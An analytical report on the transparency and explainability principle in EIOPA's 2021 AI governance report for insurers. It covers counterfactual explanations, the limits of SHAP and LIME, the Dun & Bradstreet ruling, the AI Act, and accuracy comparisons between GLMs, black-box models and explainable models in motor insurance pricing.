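# Transparency and explainability of insurance AI in the 2021 report of EIOPA's digital ethics group

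## The report and its definitions of transparency and explainability

Insurers use artificial intelligence to set premiums, decide whom to cover, settle claims and look for fraud. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) is the EU body that tries to get national insurance supervisors to apply the same rules in the same way. In June 2021 it published *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles*, a report in which its Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics set out six principles for insurers that use AI. One of them, on transparency and explainability, covers what an insurer should disclose about a system, to whom, and what it may do when nobody can fully explain how the system reached a result.

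### The expert group and the standing of its report

EIOPA set up the group after reviewing the use of data analytics in motor and health insurance. Of the European insurers that took part in the review, 31% were already using AI in 2018 and another 24% were trying it out. EIOPA (2019) called for candidates from the industry, universities and consumer associations, and that September it announced the group and its forty members. According to the affiliations in the report's annex, thirteen of the forty members who finished the work came from insurers or pension companies (AXA, Aviva and Zurich among them), seven from universities, and five from consumer or financial-inclusion organisations such as BEUC, the European federation of consumer associations. The rest included consultants, actuaries, a broker, a lawyer and a trade unionist. Three people chaired the group: Esko Kivisaari and Lutz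 Wilhelmy, both listed under the Actuarial Association of Europe, and Pedro Écija Serrano of the accounting firm Grant Thornton. Industry people outnumbered consumer representatives, which is relevant where the principle makes allowances for insurers.

EIOPA (2021) called the report's guidance "non-binding and illustrative", and said it would use the findings to identify possible supervisory initiatives. The report gives the group's views, which are not necessarily EIOPA's. Members supported the overall framework but did not necessarily agree with every statement, and they openly disagreed about credit scores. Some would let insurers use certain credit scores for pricing in some lines of business, while others would allow them, if at all, only to guard against customers who do not pay. The group also expected parts of its advice to become outdated, and named explainability as one of the areas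 where research was moving fastest.

### The wording of the principle

The six principles are proportionality, fairness and non-discrimination, transparency and explainability, human oversight, data governance and record keeping, and robustness and performance. The expert group adapted most of them from the 2019 ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group on AI. Those guidelines treat accountability as a separate requirement, but the insurance group worked it mainly into transparency and record keeping. The transparency and explainability principle therefore also contains a condition about redress, meaning the ways a customer can challenge a decision and have it corrected.

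Under the transparency principle, insurers should fit the type of explanation to the use of AI and to the person who receives it. They should strive to use explainable models, especially in high-impact uses, which could seriously harm customers or the insurer. In certain cases they may combine explainability with other governance measures, provided that these keep the firm accountable and give people access to adequate redress. Explanations should be meaningful and easy to understand, to help people make informed decisions. Insurers should tell consumers openly what data their models use, and make sure consumers know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limitations are.

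The word "strive" commits insurers only to making an effort, and the clause after it is a permission. An insurer could therefore use an opaque model for a high-impact purpose and still claim to follow the principle, if it had tried to find an explainable one and had provided an adequate substitute for the missing explanation.

### Transparency, explainability and traceability

The expert group defined transparency broadly, as giving information about the use, nature or design of an AI system and about its variables and parameters. Explainability is one part of transparency, the ability to explain the system's output to a particular audience, and especially "the weight / influence and causal relationship of a specific variable" in that output. Whether a model is explainable therefore depends on the audience, since an actuary may understand an explanation that a policyholder cannot.

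Traceability is closely related to transparency and explainability, and the group covered it in a different chapter, under record keeping. It means an insurer keeps records of its data and modelling methods so that someone can trace and verify a decision if a customer disputes it.

Suppose a driver receives a motor quote of €900. The insurer is being transparent if it tells the driver that a model set the premium from age, car, postcode and mileage. If it adds that the postcode raised the premium by €150, it has explained part of the output. The decision is traceable if the insurer stores the inputs and the exact version of the model, so that an auditor can run the quote again next year. A traceable decision may still be unexplained, since a neural network may return exactly €900 every time while nobody can say why the answer is not €700. Conversely, a rate table that anyone can read is little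 use in a dispute if the insurer has overwritten it and no longer knows which version applied on the day of the quote.

### What "causal relationship" can mean

The group was not careful enough with the words "causal relationship" in the definition. A variable can drive a model's output without causing the insured risk. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), a paper on methods for explaining AI models, calls the distinction between the causal structure of a model and that of the phenomenon it models "crucial but easily overlooked".

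The group's chapter on fairness provides an example, credit scores and floods, that shows how an input can affect a price without affecting the risk being insured. Suppose that a home insurer's model quotes €400 for flood cover to a householder with a good credit score, and €480 for the same house if the score is poor. Within the model, the score is a cause of the price, since changing only the score moves the price by €80. But if the householder pays off a debt and the score improves, the premium falls while the chance of a flood stays the same. The score might still predict claims in the insurer's data without causing them, for instance if people with less money tended to buy houses on lower ground.

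The definition concerns a variable's role in the output, which suggests that the insurer has to explain the relationship inside the model. This is also the relationship that explanation tools can reveal, because they vary the inputs and observe how the result changes. On this reading, "your credit score added €80" is a sufficient explanation. It is also true, though a customer could easily take it to mean that the insurer has some reason to think the house is more likely to flood.

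Under fairness, the group asked that every rating factor (any characteristic that an insurer uses to set a premium) have both a correlation with claims and a causal link to them. It did not quite define the causal link. Noting that views differ, it accepted "a valid explanation or rationale" for treating otherwise similar customers differently. The report therefore makes two separate demands in similar terms, since an insurer can explain how its model arrived at a price without having a good reason for including a particular factor.

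### Black boxes and unexplained decisions

A black-box model is one that turns inputs into an output in a way people cannot easily follow. The expert group was mainly thinking of neural networks. These learn from training data which variables and combinations of variables best predict the outcome. Nobody sets a variable's weight in advance, and often there is no single weight to report, because each variable's effect depends on the values of the others.

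The usual contrast is the generalised linear model (GLM), the standard statistical model in insurance pricing. In its common multiplicative form, the premium is a base rate times one multiplier for each rating factor:

premium = base × m(age) × m(car) × m(postcode)

If a simple GLM has a base of €500 and multipliers of 1.4 for a driver aged 20, 1.1 for the car and 1.0 for the postcode, the premium is €770, and anyone can see that age raised it most. Yet the group noted that complex GLMs can be black boxes, as can gradient boosting machines, which add together the results of many small decision trees. The group did not explain why, but GLMs become harder to interpret when actuaries add interaction terms, such as an extra multiplier for young drivers of powerful cars. Twenty rating factors make 190 possible pairs, and once a model includes many of them, the effect of age varies with the car,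 the postcode and other factors. The type of model is therefore weak evidence of whether an insurer's prices are explainable, and using a GLM is not enough to show that they are.

When a model's decision has no explanation, a customer who is refused cover or charged a high premium may not learn why, or what to change to get a better one. Without the reason, customers also struggle to contest a wrong decision, which makes their right to redress hard to use. Auditors have trouble checking the system. The insurer also takes on what the group called model risk, a poor understanding of the circumstances in which the model's predictions fail. This can damage the insurer's finances if the model misprices risks, and harm customers if a bias against some of them goes unnoticed.

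The group inferred these harms from the nature of the models and did not document cases of them. The argument seems strongest for contesting decisions. It is weaker for adapting to them, since people cannot change some factors, as the group acknowledged of existing medical conditions. The harms also need different remedies. Telling an applicant that her mileage raised her premium does not show an auditor where the model fails, which is a large part of why the group recommends that explanations vary with the recipient.

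The group also made a respectable argument that automated decisions can be easier to scrutinise than human ones. Claims handlers have traditionally decided whether an insurer accepts or rejects a claim, and their prejudices could easily go undetected. An automated decision leaves a digital trail that other people can replicate and monitor. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) makes a similar argument about discrimination law. Human decisions are often opaque to outsiders and perhaps not much clearer to insiders, whereas an investigator can examine the data that an algorithm received and probe its outputs. Investigators can also question people. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) discusses affidavits, testimony and tests for bias in the example of a university admissions committee, but concludes that these almost certainly cost more than examining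 a decision model.

The group made this advantage depend on adequate records of the data and methods, and on predefined parameters that the insurer has documented. It also wrote that the automated system should be explainable, but put that word in brackets, which understates its importance. With good records and access to the system, an investigator can submit the same claim a thousand times, changing only the claimant's name or address, and count the refusals. This test would be impractical with a human claims handler. It can expose bias even in a complete black box, but it cannot give a particular claimant the reason for a refusal. For that, the insurer needs a model that somebody can explain. Investigators also may not have access to the system. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* warns that without appropriate safeguards, algorithms could make discrimination harder to detect than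 it is now.

### The law behind the principle, and the 2025 Opinion

The principle is not binding, but the expert group connected it to binding laws. Article 20(1) of the Insurance Distribution Directive, the EU's law on selling insurance, requires distributors to give customers objective and comprehensible information about the product so that they can make an informed decision. Article 5 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes transparency a general principle for handling personal data. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require firms to tell people how their data is processed and, where firms make automated decisions, to give meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

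The Directive concerns the product, and a customer may understand what a policy covers without knowing why it costs €900. Of the provisions that the group cited, only the GDPR articles address the reasoning behind a decision. They do so for automated decisions, so it is debatable whether they cover a model that only advises a human. In the group's view, the ethical use of data takes more than legal compliance, and it did not present its principles as a restatement of the law.

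EIOPA returned to the subject on 6 August 2025 in its *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025). The Opinion is addressed to national supervisors, so it will affect insurers mainly through what those supervisors expect of them. In its announcement, EIOPA (2025) stressed that the Opinion sets no new requirements. It gives guidance on how to interpret existing insurance law when insurers use AI, including the Insurance Distribution Directive and the Solvency II Directive on insurers' finances and governance. A note by the Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) describes the Opinion in similar terms.

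EIOPA's Opinion excludes systems that the EU's AI Act prohibits or classes as high-risk, and the high-risk class includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. The Act's rules for that class will apply only from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, neither the Opinion nor those rules cover life and health pricing, although the underlying insurance law still does.

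EIOPA acknowledged that it had drawn on the 2021 report, and reprinted the report's indicators for assessing impact, list of records to keep and fairness metrics in an annex to the Opinion "for illustrative purposes only". The annex includes nothing from the report's transparency chapter. EIOPA wrote its own, shorter paragraphs on explainability, which say that insurers should ensure that the outcomes of their systems "can be meaningfully explained" but do not define explainability or mention causal relationships. It based these paragraphs on Article 20(1) and other insurance rules, and put the GDPR in a footnote about laws outside its remit that may also be relevant. The legal grounds that EIOPA gave supervisors therefore omit the GDPR provision closest to a right to know the logic of a decision. In August 2027, two years after the Opinion's publication, EIOPA is due to review national supervisors'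 practices and whether their approaches have converged.

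## What consumers, supervisors and staff should each be told

EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics drew up a table to tailor explanations of pricing and underwriting to their recipients. It divides seventeen items of information among consumers, the board, and auditors and supervisors. The items include whether the insurer uses AI, the code, the training data, the model's security and any third-party technology.

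The group modelled its table on a framework from the Hogeschool Utrecht, a Dutch university of applied sciences. Its creators, van den Berg and Kuiper, expected in *XAI in the Financial Sector* (2020) that people affected by a decision would care mostly about the outcome, while auditors and supervisors would care about the process behind it. Anyone who must pass on an explanation, such as a loan officer, probably needs both. They also warned that a more complete explanation is not necessarily a better one. If a cat owner comes home to a broken glass, the word "cat" is enough, and an account of gravity and the structure of the floor would be more complete but less useful.

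### Consumers

The expert group wanted insurers to tell consumers the main rating factors behind a premium, or the reason for refusing a risk. Insurers also have to tell consumers what data the models use. For this, the group preferred a plain privacy notice or a well-designed page in an app to long, legalistic terms and conditions, which it acknowledged consumers do not always read carefully.

Besides building trust, this disclosure would let customers check that the data about them is relevant and accurate. The group also thought it would keep insurers from relying on data that customers might find intrusive or discriminatory. This last benefit seems to require a complete list of factors, because an insurer that names only the three largest could leave out a fourth that customers would object to.

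Consumers should also know when they are dealing with a machine. The group was thinking of chatbots and of robo-advisers, which recommend products such as the investments in a life policy. Insurers should explain what these systems can and cannot do and, where possible, let the customer ask for an employee. Users of a robo-adviser should be told in basic terms what its recommendations are based on, such as their appetite for risk, and whether the firm offers human advice.

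Part of this is now law. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, the AI Act has required providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious, since 2 August 2026. The duty probably does not cover a pricing model that runs behind an ordinary quote form, since the customer never converses with it. The group's table went further by listing the use of AI or automated decision-making among the things to disclose about pricing.

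### Counterfactual explanations

The expert group suggested that explanations for consumers may, in certain contexts, "function best when they are counterfactual", meaning that they show how the outcome depends on a specific variable. It cited no study of consumers in support. Van den Berg and Kuiper offered the rationale that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. They also found that most explanation methods were built for experts and that few could give customers an adequate explanation.

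The group's definition of a counterfactual explanation is too loose, since almost any statement about a rating factor describes how the outcome depends on that factor. Strictly, a counterfactual explanation has to name one input from the customer's data, a different value for it, and the result the same model would have produced with that value and every other input unchanged.

Suppose a motor insurer starts from a base premium of €400 and multiplies it by 1.5 for the driver's age, 1.2 for a powerful engine and 1.1 for the postcode:

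400 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1 = €792

Setting one multiplier at a time to 1.0 gives three counterfactuals.

| If only this were different | Premium | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| An age with no surcharge | €528 | €264 |
| A standard engine | €660 | €132 |
| A postcode with no surcharge | €720 | €72 |

This driver would learn from a list of main factors that age, engine and postcode raised her premium, in that order, but not whether a different car would save her €20 or €200. She would know that if the insurer told her, "with a standard engine you would pay €660". If the insurer also disclosed the multipliers, she could work out the €660 herself, but only because the tariff is so simple. If the effect of the engine depended on the driver's age, no single multiplier would give her the answer.

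The group blurred the distinction between a counterfactual explanation and a list of the most influential rating factors. Its table combines the two as one item, and its text moves straight from counterfactuals to the example of telling consumers their main rating factors. An insurer could therefore provide a ranked list of factors and claim to have given a counterfactual explanation.

The three savings in the table add up to €468, but the driver pays only €392 more than the base premium, because the multipliers compound and the saving from changing one factor depends on the others. If she changed both the engine and the postcode, she would pay €600, saving €192 rather than the €204 obtained by adding the two separate savings. For an older driver with no age surcharge at the same postcode, the same engine would add only €88. The "weight / influence" of a variable, which the group included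 in its definition of explainability, therefore varies even in a model this simple, and an insurer has to state which cases it is comparing.

Holding everything else constant is also difficult in practice, because a driver usually cannot change the engine without changing the car. Another car may differ in value, repair costs and theft record, and if the insurer prices those too, the real quote will not be €660. A counterfactual for an actual alternative car would be more reliable, though the insurer could still change its tariff before she buys one.

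The group compared its approach with two national laws. By its account, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles consumers who ask for their credit score to learn the key factors that lowered it, up to four. Belgian law requires insurers to be fully transparent about the criteria they take into account for six types of policy: motor, fire, life, health, legal assistance and civil liability. On those descriptions, a US-style notice would list the driver's age, engine and postcode, but not the figure of €660. A Belgian one would omit the figure too, but it would add criteria that made no difference to her price, which makes it the better check on the use of intrusive data.

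### Factors that customers cannot change, and factors they can misstate

Customers cannot act on an explanation about a past illness, and they may well find it hurtful. An example is telling a life insurance applicant that she would have been charged €400 instead of €600 if she had not had cancer eight years ago.

It could still help her contest the price, even though she cannot change the past. She may discover that the insurer has the wrong date or has confused her with a relative. She can also argue that an illness so long ago should no longer count, or apply to an insurer that treats the illness differently.

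A different counterfactual might help her more, such as "If ten years had passed since your treatment, you would pay €450", because she would then know when to apply again. The insurer chooses the alternative value, and the group gave no guidance on how to choose it. An insurer could satisfy the strict definition by telling a 20-year-old driver what she would pay at 45, without telling her what she would pay with a cheaper car, which she could buy tomorrow.

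The expert group also worried that counterfactual explanations might encourage some dishonest consumers to cheat. If a driver learns that a lower mileage would save €100, he may simply declare a lower mileage. The group proposed that insurers verify what customers tell them, which seems better than withholding the explanation. The risk varies by factor, because an insurer can check an engine against the vehicle's registration but may have to rely on the customer's word for where the car is parked at night. Where an insurer sells online, a dishonest applicant can often fill in the quote form several times with different answers and compare the prices, so withholding explanations would mostly deprive honest customers. However, the group allowed insurers to withhold details about fraud detection.

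### The customer's legal right to an explanation

Some customers now have a legal right to something like what the group recommended. The main authority is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrets excused it from telling her more. Yet the score it disclosed to her indicated very good credit standing.

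An Austrian court had already found that the agency owed CK meaningful information about the logic of the decision, and a second court had to determine what that meant in practice. The second court's expert thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that led to the same value. The agency would also give her a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify this information.

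The Court of Justice of the European Union set a different standard, holding that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism worked and the result it reached. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the person understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the system does not excuse the firm from explaining it.

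The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, though the judges did not call it that. By this standard, telling the driver that she would have paid €660 with a standard engine seems to be the right kind of answer. The judges did not require such an explanation, but said that a court may accept it for profiling of this sort.

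They also rejected the idea that a firm can refuse disclosure simply by claiming trade secrecy. A firm that wants to protect secrets has to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

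In insurance, the right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An automatic refusal of health cover very plausibly qualifies. It is much less clear whether setting a motor premium €132 higher than it might have been does. The Court recognised the right mainly because people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the grounds for it, and this seems at least as true of insurance as of phone contracts.

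Five months later, EIOPA asked for less in paragraph 3.28 of its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). Insurers should tell customers that they are interacting with an AI system. If a decision materially affects a customer, the insurer should also clarify "the influence of the AI system on the decision" in simple, non-technical language, but only if the customer asks. The 2021 group did not make disclosure of the main rating factors depend on a request. Customers also won't think to ask unless they suspect that a model was involved.

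The wording is also weaker because it refers to the influence of the system rather than of a rating factor. An insurer might reply, "Our model proposed your premium and no employee changed it," which is an accurate description of the system's influence but leaves out age, engine and postcode. EIOPA added that the answer should allow customers to make informed decisions, and a supervisor could reject such a reply on that basis. But neither rating factors nor counterfactuals appear in paragraph 3.28.

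The AI Act has its own version of the right. *Article 86*, published online by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Paragraph 3.28 lacks the second part. Unlike the right in CK's case, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it can cover a decision by an underwriter who relies on a model's output. But it covers only certain high-risk systems, which in insurance are those used for life and health pricing, not motor. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

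It is unclear when customers can begin to rely on the right in Article 86. Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave the starting date as 2 August 2026 in a manual for consumers, but that was before the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponement applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so one could argue that the right already exists. However, Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and without them Article 86 may have nothing to apply to.

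### Supervisors and auditors

Supervisors and auditors need a global explanation, which covers how the whole model works, including its features, parameters and the interactions between them. The expert group wanted this mainly so that they could find the circumstances in which the model predicts badly. For pricing, an insurer should be able to show them that the principles behind its tariff are sound, partly because a tariff that is too low can threaten its solvency.

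In the motor example, the global explanation is the multipliers for every age, engine and postcode, together with the method that produced them. An auditor can compare the 1.5 multiplier for young drivers with their past claims and ask whether it should be 1.3. The driver's counterfactuals don't help with this, because they would describe the model just as accurately if the 1.5 were a mistake.

The group would give supervisors the right to comprehensive information, even where it includes the insurer's intellectual property, because they could not audit the system without it. It also wanted insurers' intellectual property respected, so that disclosure does not disadvantage them against competitors. Both aims can be met if the supervisor keeps the material confidential. The Court of Justice of the European Union relied on much the same arrangement when it directed that trade secrets be given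 to the authority or the court.

EIOPA kept the requirement of a "global and comprehensive explanation" for authorities and auditors. An insurer that buys a model from an outside supplier may be unable to give one, because the supplier may refuse to reveal how the model works. EIOPA still holds the insurer responsible and expects it to obtain adequate information about the system's training data, capabilities and limitations. Where the supplier's intellectual property limits this information, the insurer should reduce the resulting risks by other means, such as contract clauses, external audits and its own testing. Testing can reveal a good deal about how a purchased model behaves, but a supervisor who receives test results instead of the model's logic has less information than the 2021 group wanted supervisors to have.

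### The board, the actuarial function and other staff

The board bears ultimate responsibility for an insurer's use of AI, so the expert group wanted board members to understand the systems and their risks sufficiently. The group thought these risks included public scandals and even insolvency. Board members do not need to follow the mathematics. In the group's example of how to divide roles during development, the board approves high-impact systems and is only informed about the rest. Directors who approve a system presumably need to know what could go wrong with it and who would notice.

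The actuarial function, which coordinates the calculation of an insurer's reserves and gives an opinion on its underwriting policy, needs to know more. The group says the function's head need not be an AI expert, but must be able to demonstrate enough understanding of the techniques that affect actuarial work to challenge them effectively. This is a useful test, because someone who can only repeat the developers' account of a model cannot challenge it. The group weakened the test somewhat when it allocated roles, since the actuarial function is consulted on high-impact systems but does not approve them.

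EIOPA likewise makes board members responsible for the overall use of AI and expects them to know enough about it. It makes the actuarial function responsible for the controls on AI systems within its remit, arguably a stronger role than consultation. It asks for training suited to each role, rather than repeating the more specific test of being able to challenge the model.

Claims staff and other users often have no background in programming or mathematics. The group wanted them to know a system's strengths and limitations, and to report its shortcomings to the developers. For example, a claims handler might notice that a model keeps undervaluing repairs to one make of car. Intermediaries such as brokers have to explain products to customers, so the group wanted insurers to give them more detailed information than customers receive. EIOPA reduced this to informing intermediaries, where relevant,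 that a decision was made on the basis of an AI system, which is not enough for a broker to explain to a client why the premium is €792.

Better Finance, a European federation of investors and users of financial services, addressed the position of staff when EIOPA consulted on its draft Opinion. In *BETTER FINANCE responds to EIOPA’s Public Consultation on the Opinion on AI*, Commain distinguished three levels of explainability. At the highest level, a firm can explain its governance of AI, including how it chose and tested its models, what limitations it found and how it monitors risks. At the intermediate level, it can explain how a model produces outputs, and at the lowest, it can explain a particular decision. Firms should strive for all three. The word "lowest" is a little misleading, since a customer with a complaint most needs an explanation of the particular decision, and an insurer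 can have excellent governance documents without being able to provide one.

Commain thought it unrealistic to expect every employee to explain a model or its decisions. Staff should instead be able to describe the firm's general policy on AI, tell the customer whom to ask about a questionable decision, and explain how to seek redress. This is a modest but practical standard, though it works only if customers know AI is being used and the person they are referred to can give a real explanation. Better Finance therefore wanted insurers or intermediaries to tell prospective customers about any AI system used to provide the product, and where to find out what data it uses and how.

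If a firm cannot explain how a model produces its output, Commain wanted the firm to still be able to have a human process the same data and compare the results. This could work well for a rejected claim. A handler reads the file, makes a decision and gives reasons for it, and a disagreement with the model suggests something may be wrong. It would be harder for a premium, because nobody can weigh twenty rating factors by judgement and arrive at €792, so the human would need a simpler tariff to calculate from. Even when the two results match, the handler's reasons may not explain the model's output, because the model may have relied on other grounds, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity. Commain did not specify which result should stand when the two differ, which the customer would most want to know.

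## Explainable models, black-box models and accuracy

EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics believed insurers often have to trade accuracy for explainability. In high-impact uses, it wanted insurers to be able to explain how a model reaches its decisions "even if this could be at the expense of model performance". But it also let them use black-box models if the economic benefits "undoubtedly" outweigh the risks. These positions can conflict, because a pricing model can both affect customers seriously and be very profitable. How badly they conflict depends on how much accuracy an insurer loses by choosing a model people can understand.

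### Three routes to an explainable system

The group took its three approaches from guidance by the Alan Turing Institute and the UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection. The simplest is to use a model that is explainable in itself, such as a decision tree or a linear regression. The group wanted insurers to prefer such models wherever explainability matters more than accuracy, although these models are poorly suited to tasks like recognising images or speech.

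An insurer can also use a black-box model and add a tool such as SHAP or LIME, which estimates how much each input contributed to a particular output. The insurer should then document the tool's limitations and test the model thoroughly.

Under the hybrid approach, the insurer sets prices with an explainable model, such as a GLM, and trains a black box on the same data as a "challenger". Suppose the challenger predicts far more claims than the GLM for young drivers of powerful cars. The actuaries investigate, find that the GLM has no multiplier for that combination, and add one. The group thought that challengers can make the production model more explainable. They seem instead to improve its predictions, since every interaction the actuaries add makes the GLM slightly harder to read. If the actuaries copy a feature from the challenger without understanding it, they also make the GLM harder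 to explain, which is why the group wanted insurers to document and explain whatever they adopt.

### Why an attribution is not advice

SHAP relies on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players. Suppose a motor insurer's model charges these premiums:

| | Standard car | Powerful car |
|---|---|---|
| Older driver | €400 | €450 |
| Young driver | €600 | €900 |

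A young driver with a powerful car pays €500 more than an older driver with a standard one. To divide the €500, the method starts at €400 and adds the two characteristics one at a time, in both possible orders. Youth adds €200 if it comes first and €450 if it comes after the car. The car adds €50 if it comes first and €300 if it comes after youth. The Shapley values are the averages:

youth = (200 + 450) / 2 = €325

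car = (50 + 300) / 2 = €175

The values add up to exactly €500, which is much of the method's appeal. But a driver who learns that her car accounts for €175 of her premium will probably expect to save that much by choosing a standard car. She would save €300, because her premium would fall from €900 to €600. €250 of her premium comes from the combination of youth and a powerful car. The method assigns half of this to each characteristic, although all of it would disappear if she changed the car. Nobody in the table would save €175 by switching. The insurer can find the correct figure by running the model again with a standard car, even if the model is a black box.

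### The limits of SHAP and LIME

With twenty rating factors there are over a million combinations, so SHAP often has to estimate the values from a sample. To leave a factor out, it usually fills in values from other customers, as though the factors were independent. The group warned that they may not be, which makes the explanation less reliable. For example, to measure the effect of how long a 19-year-old has held her licence, the tool may replace her one year with thirty. The model's training data contains no such driver, so it could predict almost anything for her, but the prediction still goes into the average.

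*Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) proposes training another neural network to estimate the averages that SHAP needs, and tests this on French motor data. This should keep the combinations realistic, but the insurer then depends on one neural network to explain another. The method can also give credit to a factor that the model does not use. If a model uses only how long a driver has held a licence, learning that she is 19 still raises her expected premium, because 19-year-olds have new licences.

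LIME makes small changes to a customer's data, runs the black box on each altered version, and fits a simple model to the results. The user decides how similar an altered version must be to count, and the group noted that small changes in this choice can produce significantly different explanations. Suppose the premium falls by €100 with each year of age until 25 and then stays flat. For a 24-year-old customer, a straight line fitted to ages 23 to 25 falls by €100 a year. If the user includes ages 18 to 30 with equal weight, the line falls by about €62 a year. The customer could not learn from either figure that her premium will drop once more and then stop falling.

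The group feared that such tools may give a "false impression of understanding". Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025) give an example in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, which examines a model of claim costs built with XGBoost, a program that combines many decision trees. For one driver chosen at random, ordinary SHAP values could understate how important age and years of driving experience were once interactions were included. SHAP recovered a model's own effects perfectly when the researchers applied it to an explainable model without interactions, but that is where an insurer would need it least.

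The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (Laub, Pho and Wong, 2025) summarises her argument that an explanation added afterwards only approximates the model's logic and may misrepresent it. She also argued that an interpretable model can predict about as well if the data are well prepared and the inputs are meaningful. The paper adds that a developer can deliberately train a model so that explanation tools such as SHAP miss its real logic. A supervisor who doubts an insurer's honesty should therefore give little weight to the insurer's own SHAP results.

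### The argument for allowing black boxes

The group did not spell out an argument for its exception, but it seems to need these premises:

1. The extra accuracy of a black box is worth having.
2. No explainable model is as accurate.
3. Human oversight, data management, testing and redress can replace what an explanation would provide.

The group allowed insurers to use a black-box model where the benefits exceed the risks "and/or" there is no alternative. This wording does not always require an insurer to show that explainable models are worse. An insurer with a good explainable model could therefore choose a black box because it would make more money.

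*Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (Henckaerts, Côté and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence of what the accuracy is worth, using a Belgian motor portfolio of 163,212 policyholders from 1997. Boosted trees consistently predicted the number of claims better than a GLM, but no method was clearly best at predicting their cost. The researchers estimated that an insurer using boosted trees against a GLM tariff would make an average profit of about 3.3%. By the same formula, an insurer using the GLM against a boosted tariff would make about 2%, because each model could be used to find customers whom the other had mispriced. The 3.3% is therefore not simply the value of greater accuracy.

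Total premiums were nearly the same, at €26.1 million with boosted trees and €26.4 million with the GLM, so the choice of model mostly changed how the total was split among customers. For half of them, the two premiums differed by more than 12%. The boosted trees gave drivers aged around 75 an average discount of 30%. More accurate prices help an insurer keep its good risks and are arguably fairer. But a customer has more reason to ask for an explanation when her premium depends heavily on the insurer's choice of model.

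### Comparing models on motor insurance data

Researchers usually score these models with a measure of error called a loss, where lower is better. Studies scale the loss differently, so the numbers can be compared only within a study.

Many of the comparisons use the same French motor data. In *The Credibility Transformer* (2024), a GLM has a loss of 24.102 on new data, a group of ordinary neural networks 23.783, and the best network 23.711. The best network's loss is 1.6% below the GLM's, but this understates the difference because accidents are largely a matter of chance, and even a model that treats all drivers alike has a loss of 25.445. The GLM improves on that by 1.343 and the best network by 1.734, which is 29% more.

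The advantage varies by country. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts, in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data* (2023), tested a hybrid that combines a GLM with a neural network. Averaged over six test samples, its loss on claim frequency was 0.9% below the GLM's in the French data, 0.5% in the Belgian and 0.4% in the Australian, with practically no difference in the Norwegian. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) puts the gap between a neural network and a GLM at 1.0% on the French data.

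These results suggest that black boxes often slightly outperform a GLM, but they do not show that black boxes outperform every explainable model. Laub and colleagues built an explainable model with a separate small neural network for each rating factor and for selected pairs of factors. The model adds up the networks' outputs and converts the sum into an expected number of claims. On the Belgian data it used seven factors and five pairs, so an actuary can inspect the whole model in twelve charts. The explainable boosting machine tested by Krúpová and colleagues has a similar structure but uses small decision trees instead of neural networks.

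| Test | GLM | Black box | Explainable machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim frequency, Laub and colleagues | 38.03 | 37.95 (neural network) | 37.88 |
| Claim cost, Krúpová and colleagues | 0.7364 | 0.7332 (XGBoost) | 0.7318 |
| Claim frequency, Krúpová and colleagues | 0.3339 | 0.3338 (XGBoost) | 0.3336 |

The explainable models perform slightly better in all three rows. However, Laub and colleagues were testing their own design, and Krúpová and colleagues' significance tests did not establish a single best model. One test favoured the GLM over XGBoost for claim costs, despite the GLM's higher loss, while another favoured XGBoost. Their GLM was also unusually good because they used the explainable boosting machine to choose and group its rating factors. This resembles the challenger approach, except that the challenger was explainable too.

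An explainable structure does not guarantee good predictions. A simpler relative of Laub and colleagues' model came last in both of Krúpová and colleagues' comparisons. GAMboost, another boosting method, did clearly better than the explainable boosting machine on claim frequency, with a loss 1.1% below the GLM's. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) describes a neural network built around pairs of factors as a strong model on the French data, where black boxes have a larger advantage over the GLM. This is encouraging, because people can inspect pairs more easily than combinations of eight or ten factors.

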